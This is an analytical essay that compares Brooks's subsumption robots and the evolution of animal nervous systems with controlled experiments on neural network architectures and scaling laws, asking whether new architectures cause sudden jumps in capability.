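Brooks criticized Shakey, the Cart and similar robots for sensing the world, building a model of it and planning within that model before acting. They spent most of their computing time on perception and modelling, so the world might have changed by the time they moved. Researchers had assumed they could extend these early systems to changing surroundings after solving the easier case of static ones, but according to Brooks, nobody ever did.

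His alternative, the *subsumption architecture*, builds a controller in layers that run at the same time, each responsible for a behaviour. A layer consists of small finite-state machines with a little storage and a timer, connected by wires that carry short messages. To add a behaviour, the engineer connects new machines to the existing wires without changing the old ones. A new machine can block the messages on a wire or replace them with its own. If it stops sending, the old behaviour resumes within a fraction of a second.

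Shakey also had layered software, and Kuipers and colleagues call it the first robot controlled this way. But its upper layers selected actions and called the lower ones to carry them out, whereas in a subsumption robot the lower layers keep working whether or not the higher ones intervene. Walter's tortoise is a closer ancestor of the subsumption robot because its response to obstacles overrode its attraction to light. In 1984, Moravec had also imagined a similar arrangement, in which a robot sent to fetch a cup constantly runs a cliff detector that takes over when the robot nears a staircase.

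#### A walking robot in eight stages

*A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes the best-documented example, a six-legged robot later known as Genghis. It was 35 centimetres long and weighed about a kilogram. It ran on four 8-bit processors, with about one kilobyte of working memory and ten kilobytes for programs. Brooks added finite state machines to its control network in eight stages, and the robot worked after each one.

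| Stage | New behaviour | Machines in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stands up | 12 |
| 2 | Walks, without regard to the ground | 32 |
| 3 | Eases off a leg that meets too much force | 44 |
| 4 | Lifts a leg higher after it hits something | 50 |
| 5 | Lifts its front legs higher when its whiskers touch an obstacle | 52 |
| 6 | Corrects strong forward or backward tilting | 54 |
| 7 | Stands still until something warm moves nearby, then walks | 56 |
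| 8 | Turns towards the movement and follows it | 57 |

Walking results from several machines acting together, none of which contains a description of it. One machine signals a leg to lift. A reflex swings any raised leg forward, and another reflex puts it down. As a leg swings forward, a balancing machine adds up the positions of all six legs and compensates by moving the other legs slightly backwards, which pushes the body forward. To change the gait, Brooks replaced only the machine that signals the legs to lift. One version lifted three legs together every 1.2 seconds, and another lifted a single leg every 0.4 seconds.

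He also measured some of the improvements. When the robot walked over an obstacle 5 centimetres high, the standard deviation of its forward and backward tilt readings was 3.6 after stage 2, 2.3 after stage 3 and 1.9 after stage 6. The body, sensors and processors stayed the same, so the extra machines caused the improvement, and few robotics experiments isolate the controller's effect so well.

The results count against a simple version of Moravec's explanation, since a robot with very little computing power crossed rough ground and followed a slowly walking person. But it avoided the hardest part of the problem by using sensors that respond directly to moving warmth, so it never had to find a person in a television picture. It also had no map and no way to accept a goal such as blocking a door two rooms away. Its range of behaviours was different from Shakey's but not obviously wider.

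The range of what the robot could do grew by small additions within one architecture, as Brooks had intended, so the stages don't show that subsumption caused a sudden jump either. To show that subsumption was better than the older architecture, he would have needed to test a controller that senses, models and plans on the same six-legged body, and the paper reports no such comparison.

#### Could the layers go on accumulating?

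In 1991 the cognitive scientist David Kirsh objected that this method had limits. He accepted that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that some kinds of perception, learning and control require concepts, or become much simpler with them, so a creature with concepts can do vastly more. A robot can avoid whatever touches its whiskers without a concept of a box. But to work out that a box it saw earlier would block a door in another room, it needs some way to represent boxes and doors that are out of sight.

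Brooks answered such worries by arguing that most of what people do each day is routine activity in a changing but fairly harmless world, with little planning or problem-solving. He also thought that intelligent behaviour could arise from separate parts that each interact with the world, without a complete internal model. Some researchers were already putting a traditional planner on top of a reactive system. Brooks thought this had improved performance a little but had only pushed the planner's limits somewhat further off.

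The two positions are partly compatible. Even if routine activity makes up most of life, the rest may include much of what people want robots to do. The two sides also disagree about what further layers would achieve, and building a robot that follows people does not resolve that. Brooks's walker stopped at eight layers. Kirsh's objection would no longer have been convincing if someone had kept adding layers until a robot could carry out an errand across several rooms.

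Moravec was sceptical of new methods in general. In 1991 he listed several that had attracted attention during the 1980s as solutions to robot control: expert systems, the logic language Prolog, neural networks, fuzzy logic and massive parallelism. He wrote that each produces some simple showcase demonstrations, "then bogs down on real problems". He did not name subsumption. The pattern fits Shakey, and it is a useful warning that a robot may not reliably do everything it has been shown doing. It is less useful as a verdict on the methods themselves, because neural networks later became central to robotics, with far more computing power and data than anyone had in 1991.

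### What changed in factories and warehouses

Industrial robots are a better test of reliable range, because a factory will not keep a machine that often fails. The first one, a Unimate, started work in a General Motors plant in 1961. It had no general-purpose computer and repeated a series of arm positions stored on a magnetic drum. In the mid-1970s, Cincinnati Milacron in the United States and ASEA in Sweden began to sell arms controlled by small computers.

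Industrial robots took on few new kinds of work between the early 1960s and 1991. By Moravec's account, Unimation's arms of the early 1960s did spray painting, spot welding and parts transfer. By 1984, cameras were also helping some arms find and identify parts. The profitable uses Moravec named in 1991 were spray painting, spot welding and electronics assembly. Computer control probably made the old tasks easier to set up and more precise.

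Moravec gave an economic explanation. An arm on an assembly line works under almost the same conditions every time, so an efficient specialised method is better value than a general one that also copes with rare events. Factories had spent heavily to make conditions uniform, which removed much of the need for a flexible controller. Slow growth in the range of tasks industrial arms performed is therefore weak evidence about what computers could have done with them.

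Computers transformed the scheduling of driverless warehouse and factory vehicles but left their steering almost unchanged. This lack of change is more telling because vehicles faced more varied conditions. In the frozen-food warehouses that Moravec described in 1984, a central computer coordinated driverless fork-lift trucks, but each truck still followed wires under the floor. When something unexpected blocked the way, a person had to deal with it. General Motors was building a plant where about 50 robots would make axles and computers would be able to reassign work if a machine broke down. The carts running between the robots would also follow buried wires.

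In 2000, most automatic vehicles still followed wires, although installing these cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and fixed the routes permanently. Since the late 1980s, small companies had offered vehicles that instead used onboard computers to recognise walls, doorways and bar codes. Some ran for years without a fault on routes that engineers had repeatedly corrected. A shifted bar code or a blocked corridor could still disrupt their navigation.

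Many customers were interested at first, but most gave up when they learned what installation involved. An experienced programmer had to tune the software for each section of a route and come back whenever the route changed. For these buyers, the programming was as much of an obstacle as the wires under the floor, even though a stored program should in theory make a new behaviour easy to add.

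## What animal nervous systems show

Moravec's comparison rests on the claim that nervous systems suddenly widened what animals could do. The dates do not fit this claim well, because animals probably had nerves long before the Cambrian explosion. A combination of brains, eyes, limbs and predators appeared during the explosion.

### What exploded, and when

Until about 540 million years ago, animals were small, slow and soft. Most sat on the sea floor and filtered food from the water, with bodies shaped like fronds, tubes or sacs. Only about 15 million years later, the animals fossilised at Chengjiang in China had jointed legs, fins, armour and image-forming eyes. *The Cambrian Explosion and the Origins of Embodied Cognition* (Trestman, 2013) reports that fossils of this period include probable members of every living *phylum* (a major group with its own body plan) that could be expected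 to leave fossils. Few phyla, if any, have originated since.

Prescott and Ibbotson (1997), in *A robot trace-maker*, estimate that the Cambrian explosion lasted ten to twenty million years, while Trestman allows a few tens of millions, probably in several pulses. Twenty million years is less than 4% of the time since, but it is long enough for natural selection to work by small steps. Darwin suspected that the ancestors of the Cambrian animals were missing only because their fossils had not survived. Palaeontologists have since found earlier animals, most of them quite unlike the Cambrian ones. Most researchers in the field now accept that the change was real.

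Jellyfish, sea anemones and their relatives, the cnidarians, have nerve nets but no central brain. Prescott (2007), in *Forced moves or good tricks in design space?*, concludes from fossils that cnidarians were alive in the Ediacaran, the period before the Cambrian, and that they were probably the first animals with nervous systems. Trestman cites an estimate that the lineages of living cnidarians separated about 680 million years ago. If their common ancestor had a nerve net like its descendants, nervous systems existed about 140 million years before the Cambrian explosion.

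These nets can control several behaviours. The jellyfish *Aurelia aurita* has one net that makes its bell pulse and another that moves its tentacles to feed. The sea anemone *Actinia* uses a single net for both feeding and escape, with impulses at a different frequency for each. Living cnidarians have had as long to evolve as any other animal, so their Ediacaran ancestors may have done less. Either way, the fossil record shows no sudden jump in what animals could do when nerves first appeared.

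### Causes that worked together

Biologists have proposed many causes for the explosion. Trestman reviews the main ones and asks what each leaves out.

| Proposed cause | How it would help | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| More oxygen in sea and air | Allows bigger bodies and energetic movement | Levels were apparently sufficient tens of millions of years earlier |
| Genes that lay out the body | Allow complex bodies to develop | Many lineages had shared the core genes for tens of millions of years |
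| Predation | Hunters and prey force each other to evolve better weapons and defences | What started the hunting |
| Eyes that form images | Let hunters find prey at a distance | Ark clams and fan worms have such eyes but do not hunt |

These causes are compatible. Oxygen and the right genes had to be in place, and predation could then explain why so many groups changed at once. The genes may also explain why the explosion of new body plans never happened again, even after the extinction at the end of the Permian period killed about 95% of species. Once early development depends on a network of interacting genes, almost any basic change to the network is fatal.

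Trestman thinks the trigger was a change in what brains could do. He points out that an eye grafted onto a sponge would form an image, but the sponge would not start hunting. A hunter needs what he calls *basic cognitive embodiment*. It must judge where things are and how they are moving, treat a colour, a smell and a position as belonging to one object, and allow for its own body, for example by discounting the way its view shifts when it turns its head. He argues that legs, claws and sharp eyes would be useless without these abilities. On his account, arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs, acquired them first and became the leading predators, and other animals evolved armour, camouflage and burrowing in response.

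Of about 34 phyla, only arthropods, chordates (the group that includes vertebrates) and molluscs (mainly octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) have members that combine jointed or grasping limbs, good distance senses and active movement. Trestman cites as his main evidence that no lineage has such a body without the matching cognitive abilities, or the abilities without the body.

The match is striking, but it covers only three cases and cannot show which came first. Trestman relies partly on early chordates' large eyes and streamlined bodies to infer that they had the abilities, so the fossils are not separate evidence about the brain. He also says that the abilities required some earlier change in how nervous systems organise control, and that nobody knows what it was. His hypothesis therefore allows for architecture as a cause but does not identify the architecture.

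### Reading behaviour from trails

Soft-bodied animals rarely left remains, but some left tracks and burrows in the mud. These *trace fossils* record what the animals did. The earliest feeding trails are scribbles that often cross themselves, so the animals were searching mud they had already searched. By the end of the Ediacaran, some trails form spirals, or run back and forth in neat loops without crossing. Early Cambrian trails and burrows go deeper and have several levels and branches. Some of the improvement in foraging therefore came before the Cambrian explosion.

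Trails show how an animal moved more clearly than why. The living beach worm *Paraonis fulgens* makes a compact looping pattern that looks like a grazing trail but is a trap. The worm lines its burrow with mucus, which catches micro-organisms, and returns repeatedly to collect them. Estimates of when trails became more complex can also be wrong. Prescott and Ibbotson note that the geologist Adolf Seilacher believed trails had grown steadily more complex for about 100 million years after the Cambrian began, until new finds suggested that most of the increase came during the Cambrian explosion.

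In 1969 Seilacher and David Raup wrote a computer program that drew similar trails from a few reactions: stay close to the old trail, don't cross it, make a U-turn now and then, and otherwise go forward. Prescott and Ibbotson noticed that robots follow walls in much the same way and built a robot that follows its own trail.

#### The robot and its trails

The robot was a Lego vehicle 40 centimetres long that unrolled white tissue paper behind it on a dark floor. It had an arm on each side, with one light sensor close to the body and another further out. To make a spiral it used only one arm and three rules, each overriding the ones below it, as in Brooks's subsumption architecture:

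1. If the inner sensor detects paper, turn away from that side.
2. If the outer sensor does not detect paper, turn towards that side.
3. Otherwise, drive forward, drifting slightly towards that side.

These rules keep the edge of the old trail between the two sensors. At the start there is no trail, so the robot turns in a tight circle until it meets its own paper trail, and then winds outwards. The path resembles a common type of fossil spiral.

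To produce back-and-forth loops, the researchers gave the second arm the same rules and added a timer that switched control between the arms, usually every 30 seconds. After each switch, the robot turned until the newly active arm found the trail, which produced a U-turn that nobody had programmed. The pattern often began with a small spiral, as many fossil trails do. In another version, the robot looked for the old trail only just after each turn. It left gaps and sometimes bounced off the earlier track, much like the animal that made one Cambrian trail. Adding a layer that steered around obstacles produced some shorter loops. Seilacher had also suggested obstacle avoidance as an explanation for short loops in fossils.

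The spiral needs only a reactive controller, and the loops add only a timer and a record of which arm is in control. The paper marks where the robot has been, which replaces most of the memory it would otherwise need. Going from scribbles to tidy loops may therefore have taken one or two extra reflexes and no new architecture. Competition could have favoured those reflexes. In a 1973 simulation, worms that scored points for covering fresh ground evolved spirals and loops within 60 to 100 generations when the area was crowded.

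The experiment shows what is sufficient to make such trails, but not what the animals used. Prescott and Ibbotson judged the likeness by eye, without a detailed comparison with fossils. The animals probably followed their trails by touch and chemical traces, and nobody knows what most of them looked like.

The researchers also concluded that simple reflex-based robots were roughly level with animals of the late Precambrian or early Cambrian. Moravec had ranked the reflex-driven robots of 1950 far lower, level with bacteria. The rankings differ so much because each depends on the behaviour chosen for comparison.

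### Five ways to wire an animal

If a handful of reflexes can make the trails, the wiring of early nervous systems may matter less for the trails than for what it allowed later. Barron and colleagues address those later effects with their five architectures.

| Architecture | Living examples | How information flows | What it makes evolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra, jellyfish | Locally, between sensing and moving parts | Quick coordination of a large body; growing used to a stimulus or more sensitive to it; simple associations |
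| Centralised | Flatworms, nematode worms | Mostly one way, from senses through a brain to the body | Complex limbs; learning that combines several senses or depends on context |
| Recurrent | Insects | Round loops that return later results to earlier stages | Working memory; links between events separated in time; selective attention; simple prediction of an action's effects |
| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses and squid | Through several interacting loops in parallel | Skills refined by practice; prediction over different timescales; new uses for spare pathways |
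| Reflective | Humans | Along routes that the brain can represent and change | New procedures for new tasks; efficient use of symbolic language; culture that accumulates |

Biologists can partly check these categories against wiring maps. In the fruit fly's brain, two-way loops connect the main regions. The nematode's brain also has some feedback connections, but signals mostly run straight through it from sensing to movement. A "recurrent" brain is therefore one where loops are the dominant pattern, not just one that has some. The change from one-way to looping control in animals is partly a matter of degree, unlike adding the first bit of memory to a mathematical model.

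Prescott describes experiments on living flatworms that give some evidence for the value of centralised control. When researchers removed the brain of the marine flatworm *Planocera*, it could still make the component movements of swimming and crawling but never combined them into normal sequences. Another species, *Notoplana*, normally turns its whole body to seize food that touches its rear edge, and stops eating when it is full. Without a brain, it passed the food directly along its underside to its mouth, and kept doing so after its gut was full. When researchers left the brain in place and cut the main rear nerves on one side, only that side fed in the abnormal way. The body and its sense organs were otherwise unchanged, so the brain was responsible for the coordination. But the experiments don't compare two complete architectures, because a damaged centralised animal differs from one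 that evolved without a centre.

#### Why structure defines a transition

Earlier accounts of cognitive evolution mostly listed new abilities, such as language or imagination. Barron and colleagues object that abilities overlap, which makes it hard to say which are basic, and that such lists are biased towards whatever makes humans look special. They therefore define a transition as a structural change that widens what descendants can evolve, even if the change first spread only because it saved energy.

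New abilities may take a long time to appear after a new control architecture evolves. Hydra, a small freshwater relative of jellyfish, has three separate nerve networks, one for shortening its body, one for narrowing it and one for stretching in response to light. Its ancestors almost certainly had a simple, unspecialised network first. The first animal with such a network might have behaved much like its parents, only faster. The new movements came in later generations, as the network divided into specialised ones.

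Once descendants depend on such additions, they are unlikely to return to the older wiring, because it cannot easily support them. Learning can also speed up later evolution indirectly. A population that learns to cope with a new danger loses fewer members, so it keeps more genetic variety for selection to act on.

Whether a new architecture benefits an animal depends on how the animal lives, so these architectures can't be ranked from worst to best. A brain is a single point of failure, and a nematode survives damage that would cripple a more complex animal.

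Barron and colleagues call their explanations of the transitions speculative and aim only to show how they could have happened. They explain how each of the first three architectures initially improved efficiency: nerves carry signals faster than drifting chemicals, a central hub needs fewer connections than wiring everything to everything, and loops replace extra layers. They claim that efficiency drove lamination and reflection too, but do not explain in the same way how the first small step towards either was efficient.

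In *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, Nejad Kourki (2025) argues that the list also starts too late. Sponges have no neurons, but they contract their whole bodies in a slow "sneeze" that clears waste. Placozoans, microscopic flat animals, use chemical signals between neighbouring cells to fold themselves over food and form a temporary stomach. He calls the origin of this shared control "transition zero". Neurons later made this existing coordination faster and more specific. He identifies transitions by the appearance of new tissues and organs, and finds that recurrence, lamination and reflection correspond only loosely to these. Researchers who define transitions by structure can therefore still disagree about which structures count.

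### Learning as the driver

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka argue for the opposite order of cause and effect, in which animals first came under pressure to learn better and their nervous systems then changed to support the learning. In *associative learning*, an animal comes to connect one thing with another, such as a buzzer with food. *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* (Saberi, 2025) explains the two kinds they distinguish. With *limited* associative learning, an animal can connect simple signals that occur close together. With *unlimited* associative learning, it can treat a combination of sights, smells and sounds as one signal, connect it with something that happens after a delay, and build further learning on the result, so the number of things it can learn is practically endless.

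A fish with unlimited learning could discover that a striped shape with a certain smell is good to eat only when it moves slowly. *Consciousness* reports that this kind of learning has been found in all the vertebrates tested, in some arthropods, and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. The article infers from fossils that the brain structures behind it appeared in vertebrates and arthropods during the Cambrian, and in the octopus group about 250 million years later. This kind of learning evolved two or three times, depending on whether arthropods and vertebrates inherited it from a shared ancestor.

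*Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* reports that Ginsburg and Jablonka regard learning as one of the main forces behind the Cambrian explosion. Animals that learned could exploit new foods and places within a lifetime. Predators and prey that learned from each other would have escalated their contest. If every generation had to learn the same useful behaviour, selection would favour individuals that learned it faster, until it was nearly innate. Populations that learned different things could thus become different species.

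Trestman objected to an early version of the theory, arguing that simple associative learning is too widespread to explain why arthropods dominated the Cambrian seas. Restricting the claim to unlimited learning partly answers the objection, because the three groups that have it are the same three that have complex, active bodies. But again, this match doesn't show whether the learning, the bodies or something else came first.

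A further objection is that natural selection cannot build a brain for the sake of learning that only distant descendants will do. Saberi replies that selection could favour both together if each small improvement in the brain immediately allowed slightly better learning. He also reports a difficulty that other critics raised in 2021. Ginsburg and Jablonka say that unlimited learning drove the evolution of the necessary brain system, yet they allow that an animal might have the system without showing such learning. If the system can exist without the learning, something else may have produced it.

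Saberi thinks the two theories complete each other. Saving energy could have changed the wiring, the wiring could have allowed new learning, and the learning could have changed which wiring was worth the energy it used. He thinks the mixture may differ between transitions, and that neither theory covers the animals' surroundings well enough. This is plausible, but a combined theory is harder to refute because it fits whichever came first. A better test would be to look for animals that have the architecture but learn no better than their simpler relatives. Finding several would favour Barron and colleagues. The search is difficult because biologists have tested learning in few species and cannot test it in extinct ones.

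### One history, with everything changing together

The Cambrian explosion happened only once, and nobody can rerun it with the oxygen but without brains to test whether brains caused it. Arthropods, vertebrates and the octopus group aren't three independent tests, because they inherited many of the same genes and evolved in the same seas, where each was predator or prey to the others.

Some changes in wiring did evolve more than once. Prescott reports that simple brains may have evolved from nerve nets several times, since brains vary so much among the simplest flatworms. Nerve nets also seem to have condensed into rings separately in hydrozoan jellyfish and box jellyfish. Box jellyfish have eyes with lenses, swim nimbly and may chase their prey. This repetition suggests that directed movement favours centralised control. But centralised control does not guarantee an evolutionary explosion,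 since box jellyfish never diversified as arthropods did.

The contributions of body and brain are as hard to separate in animals as those of motors and learned controllers are in walking robots. A jointed leg and the nerves that coordinate it are useless without each other, so selection would have improved them in small alternating steps. Fossils from rocks millions of years apart rarely preserve the order of such steps, and they preserve brains even more rarely. In artificial networks, researchers can add loops (recurrence) or parallel layers (lamination) without changing anything else, and they have begun to test both features this way.

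## Controlled comparisons of neural network architectures

Barron, Halina and Klein have since helped test part of their theory on artificial networks. In *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025) trained feed-forward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output, alongside recurrent and laminated ones. Every network had the same tasks and training procedure.

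### Loops and parallel channels in small networks

The networks had to learn artificial grammars, which are rules that permit some strings of letters and forbid others. The simplest rules only restrict which short sequences may occur. The hardest rules link distant letters, so that the first letter limits what the fifth can be, and the fifth limits the ninth. For each grammar, the researchers generated 500 permitted and 500 forbidden strings, all 12 letters long. The networks trained on most of these strings, then classified the rest as permitted or forbidden.

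The networks had 32 to 512 units (artificial neurons) in one to three layers. Feed-forward networks received all 12 letters at once. Recurrent networks received the string through a window of 1 to 12 letters that moved one letter at a time, and they updated their memory at each step. Some also had *gates*, which control how much of the old memory is kept at each step and make training more stable.

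The table gives the researchers' estimates of the percentage of new strings that each kind of network classified correctly, adjusted for network size and depth. Guessing would score 50%.

| What the grammar restricts | Feed-forward | Plain recurrent | Gated recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which short sequences may occur | 96.5 | 95.5 | 97.8 |
| Which must occur | 91.2 | 88.1 | 93.2 |
| How often they occur | 92.5 | 89.2 | 93.7 |
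| In what order they occur | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.4 |
| Whether a pattern repeats, for example, an even number of times | 86.8 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
| How the two halves of the string match | 92.5 | 91.6 | 95.5 |
| How three parts of the string match | 92.8 | 93.2 | 96.5 |

The gated networks beat the feed-forward ones at every grade, by 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points. The plain recurrent networks did worse than the feed-forward ones at five grades and marginally better at two. (The published table puts a minus sign in front of both of these small leads, and the text counts the last one as a deficit, but the scores themselves show leads.)

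A loop alone therefore mostly lowered the score, and loops helped consistently only in networks that also had gates. Voudouris and colleagues compare the difficulty of training recurrent networks to the barrier that an animal lineage must cross to reach a new architecture. The comparison is loose, because no network in the experiment changed from one architecture to another. The plain recurrent networks might have done better with a training procedure chosen to suit them. The researchers also matched networks by number of units, which gave the gated networks a further advantage, because a gated unit has about three times as many adjustable weights as a plain recurrent one.

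#### Was there a "qualitative expansion"?

The paper reports a "qualitative expansion" in the types of input that recurrent networks can process. This is true, but it follows from the networks' design, so no score could have contradicted it. A feed-forward network with places for 12 letters cannot accept a thirteenth, while a recurrent network can keep accepting more. The difference matters for a robot because its sensors send readings continuously.

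Voudouris and colleagues also call the improvement on the most complex grammars qualitative, though it was less impressive. On the hardest grammar, the gated networks made about half as many errors as the feed-forward ones (3.5% versus 7.2%), which is a useful gain. But the feed-forward networks averaged at least 86.8% accuracy at every grade, so neither architecture could learn a kind of grammar that the other could not.

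The short strings may explain why. In theory, checking whether two halves of a string match requires a stack if the string can be any length. With 12 letters, the first letter always pairs with the seventh, the second with the eighth, and so on, so a window of seven letters has a pair at its ends. The network can check that pair, move along one letter and check the next, using one bit of memory to record whether any pair has failed. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut. Their recurrent networks did best on these grammars with windows of seven letters, and on the three-part grammars with windows of five, as expected if they used the shortcut. Both grades were also easier for the networks than the one that involves counting repetitions, although theorists rank that one lower.

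The window sizes also cause a statistical problem. The researchers' statistical model assumes that accuracy rises or falls steadily as the window grows, and in the same way for all architectures. But accuracy peaked at five or seven letters on the hardest grammars, and the feed-forward networks always had a window of all 12. The gaps between architectures are therefore probably not accurate to the number of decimal places reported.

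#### Why lamination did not help

To imitate lamination, the researchers split the hidden layers of some networks into two separate channels, which joined only at the end. This made almost no difference. Compared with their undivided counterparts, laminated feed-forward networks scored 0.08 points higher, laminated gated networks 0.07 points lower, and laminated plain recurrent networks 0.86 points lower.

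This result does not settle whether Barron and colleagues' theory is right. They describe the parallel loops of a vertebrate brain as interacting, whereas these channels could not exchange information until the final layer. They also proposed that lamination helps with long sequences of actions, such as learning a song or making a tool, and sorting strings into two groups requires no such sequences. But the result does show that a more complicated structure isn't automatically more capable.

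### Testing networks on longer sequences

A fairer test of memory uses sequences too long for shortcuts to work. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, had already run such a test on a large scale, training 20,910 networks on 15 tasks with sequences of up to 40 symbols and then testing them on sequences of 41 to 500. Networks that rely on a trick for short sequences should fail on the longer ones, unlike networks that have found the general rule.

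They compared five main architectures. Two were ordinary recurrent networks, one plain and one called an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design with gates. Two more were plain recurrent networks, one with an added stack and the other with an added tape. The fifth was the transformer. The table shows the percentage of correct output symbols on five of the tasks. Guessing would score 20% on sorting and 50% on the other four.

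| Task | Plain recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell odd counts from even | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Sort symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |
| Multiply binary numbers | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |

These differences are much sharper than those between Voudouris and colleagues' networks. Adding a stack raised the score for reversing a string from 62% to 100%, and only the network with a tape could write a string out twice. Delétang and colleagues also looked inside the networks and found that the one with a stack had learned to add each symbol to the stack until the string ended and then remove them one at a time, which is the correct method. Networks without a suitable memory did not learn to handle longer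 sequences even with much more training data.

The scores still do not show which tasks an architecture can learn reliably. Each is the best result from ten random starts, because the researchers wanted to know whether an architecture could learn the task at all. Training also failed to find some solutions. None of the networks learned multiplication. A tape is in principle enough for it, but the number of steps required grows faster than the length of the input, and these networks could not take that many.

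The transformers had two handicaps. In the main experiments they could not output intermediate steps and use them as input, so they lacked the loop that makes a transformer more powerful in theory. They also identify each symbol by a label for its position, and a sequence of 150 symbols produces labels unlike any in their training data. Delétang and colleagues think these unfamiliar labels explain much of the failure.

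Ranking tasks by the memory they require predicts transformers' failures poorly. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes two tasks that look almost identical. One is to recognise strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and the other is to recognise strings built from "ab" and "aabb". A small finite-state machine can do either, yet transformers generalise to longer strings far better on one than on the other, and no earlier theory explains why.

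#### Larger networks and a cleaner test of the loop

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* extends this kind of test to networks with 275 million parameters and to sequences 250 times longer than those in training. The tasks have four grades, in which variables keep their first value, take new values, have numbers added to them, or swap values with each other.

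The transformers learned the easier grades well at the lengths used in training, but began to make mistakes on longer sequences, even when no variable ever changed its value. Transformers without position labels failed almost immediately beyond the training length, while those with a common type of label worked up to roughly ten times that length. The recurrent networks made practically no mistakes on the first three grades at lengths up to 64,000 changes. On swaps, the transformers did not fully learn even the short sequences. Networks that mixed transformer and recurrent layers behaved much like the recurrent ones.

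A transformer and a recurrent network differ in many ways besides the loop. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks with fewer differences. The task was a version of the shell game in which five coloured balls swap places. One network passed its input through seven different transformer layers. The other applied a single layer of the same kind repeatedly, once for each swap. The two did similar amounts of computation in training. The table shows how often each network got the positions of all five balls right, averaged over three random starts.

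| Number of swaps | One layer, repeated | Seven different layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 (as in training) | 100% | 100% |
| 11 to 19 | 90.6% | 28.1% |
| 20 to 40 | 4.6% | 0% |
| 40 to 80 | About 0% | About 0% |

The loop let the network handle longer games, but did not remove the limit on length. On games of 20 to 40 swaps, a larger looped network reached 35.1%, while a larger network with twelve different layers still scored zero.

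The way the researchers wrote down the game mattered as much as the loop. The results in the table come from games that used one symbol for each swap and a network without position labels. When Jung and colleagues added position labels, the looped network's score on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 90.6% to 18.0%, lower than that of the seven-layer network without a loop. When they also wrote each swap as a short sentence, the score fell to 0.3%. In both cases the network still scored 100% on games of the length it had trained on. An experimenter who tried only the sentences would have concluded that the loop was nearly useless for longer games.

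### How scaling curves tell a step from a slope

These tasks are artificial, and most of the networks are small. To compare architectures for language models, researchers usually measure *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. As the amount of computation C used in training rises, the loss of the best model that one can train with it falls along a curve of roughly this form:

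loss = E + A × C^(−α).

E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the curve, and α sets how quickly the loss falls. Subtracting E and plotting the rest on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −α.

A new architecture can change this line in two ways. If it lowers A and leaves α unchanged, the new line runs parallel to the old one. The new architecture might then need a fifth of the computation to match the old one at every scale, so performance improves by one step and then continues to improve at the same rate as before. If the architecture raises α, the lines diverge, and the saving grows as computation increases. Such an architecture may offer little advantage, or even do worse than the old one, at small amounts of computation.

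Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured both numbers for the change from LSTMs to transformers. The LSTM was the standard network for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. The researchers trained networks of many sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, on the same web text. The slope α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. An LSTM needed about 6 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach the lower loss of 4.4.

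Later refinements of the transformer, by contrast, barely changed the slope. The researchers compared a transformer built in the style of 2017 with a modern one that differed in four components. The slopes were 0.089 and 0.093, close enough for them to treat the lines as parallel, and the modern version needed only about a quarter less computation. The small difference in slope could still matter eventually, since it would double the saving if computation grew ten-million-fold.

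The same experiment showed that testing components one at a time can exaggerate their effects. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced each of the four components with its older version separately, the losses in efficiency multiplied to a factor of 3.4. When they replaced all four together, the factor was 1.3. An older part can perform worse when the other parts were designed to work with the new one, which they compare to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T.

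#### How far to trust the slopes

The largest uncertainty comes from extending the lines. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2 × 10²³ operations, which they take as the 2025 frontier and which is about a million times more computation than most of their experiments used. They estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers reduces the computation needed at that scale by a factor of 846. They also estimated the total gain from all the improvements they studied at 2023 levels of computation. If the difference between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, that total gain could be anywhere from a factor of 485 to about 36,000.

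The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers and never put the same effort into LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues reduced the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 by turning off dropout, a standard technique that randomly disables units in training. On the other hand, their texts were only 128 tokens (words or parts of words) long, so the comparison may understate the transformer's advantage, since looking up an earlier word directly is most useful in a long text. An earlier study of speech recognition, which they cite, also found a steeper slope for transformers.

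Counting operations also leaves out a practical advantage of transformers. Unlike LSTMs, they do not have to process the words of a training text in order, so they make better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. This part of their success depended on the hardware of the time as well as on the architecture.

The slope can also change without a new architecture. In 2022, researchers found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting this balance, without changing the architecture, reduces the computation needed at the 2025 frontier by nearly a factor of ten, and that the reduction grows as models are trained with more computation.

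### Rival architectures trained alike

Later recurrent networks apparently do not share the LSTM's flatter slope, which suggests that recurrence itself did not cause it. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with the xLSTM, a modern redesign of the LSTM, and works out the best-performing model size for each training budget. When performance is plotted against size for these models, both architectures fall close to a single line. At a given budget the xLSTM performs better, because its recurrent step takes less computation than a transformer's attention, which allows a larger model.

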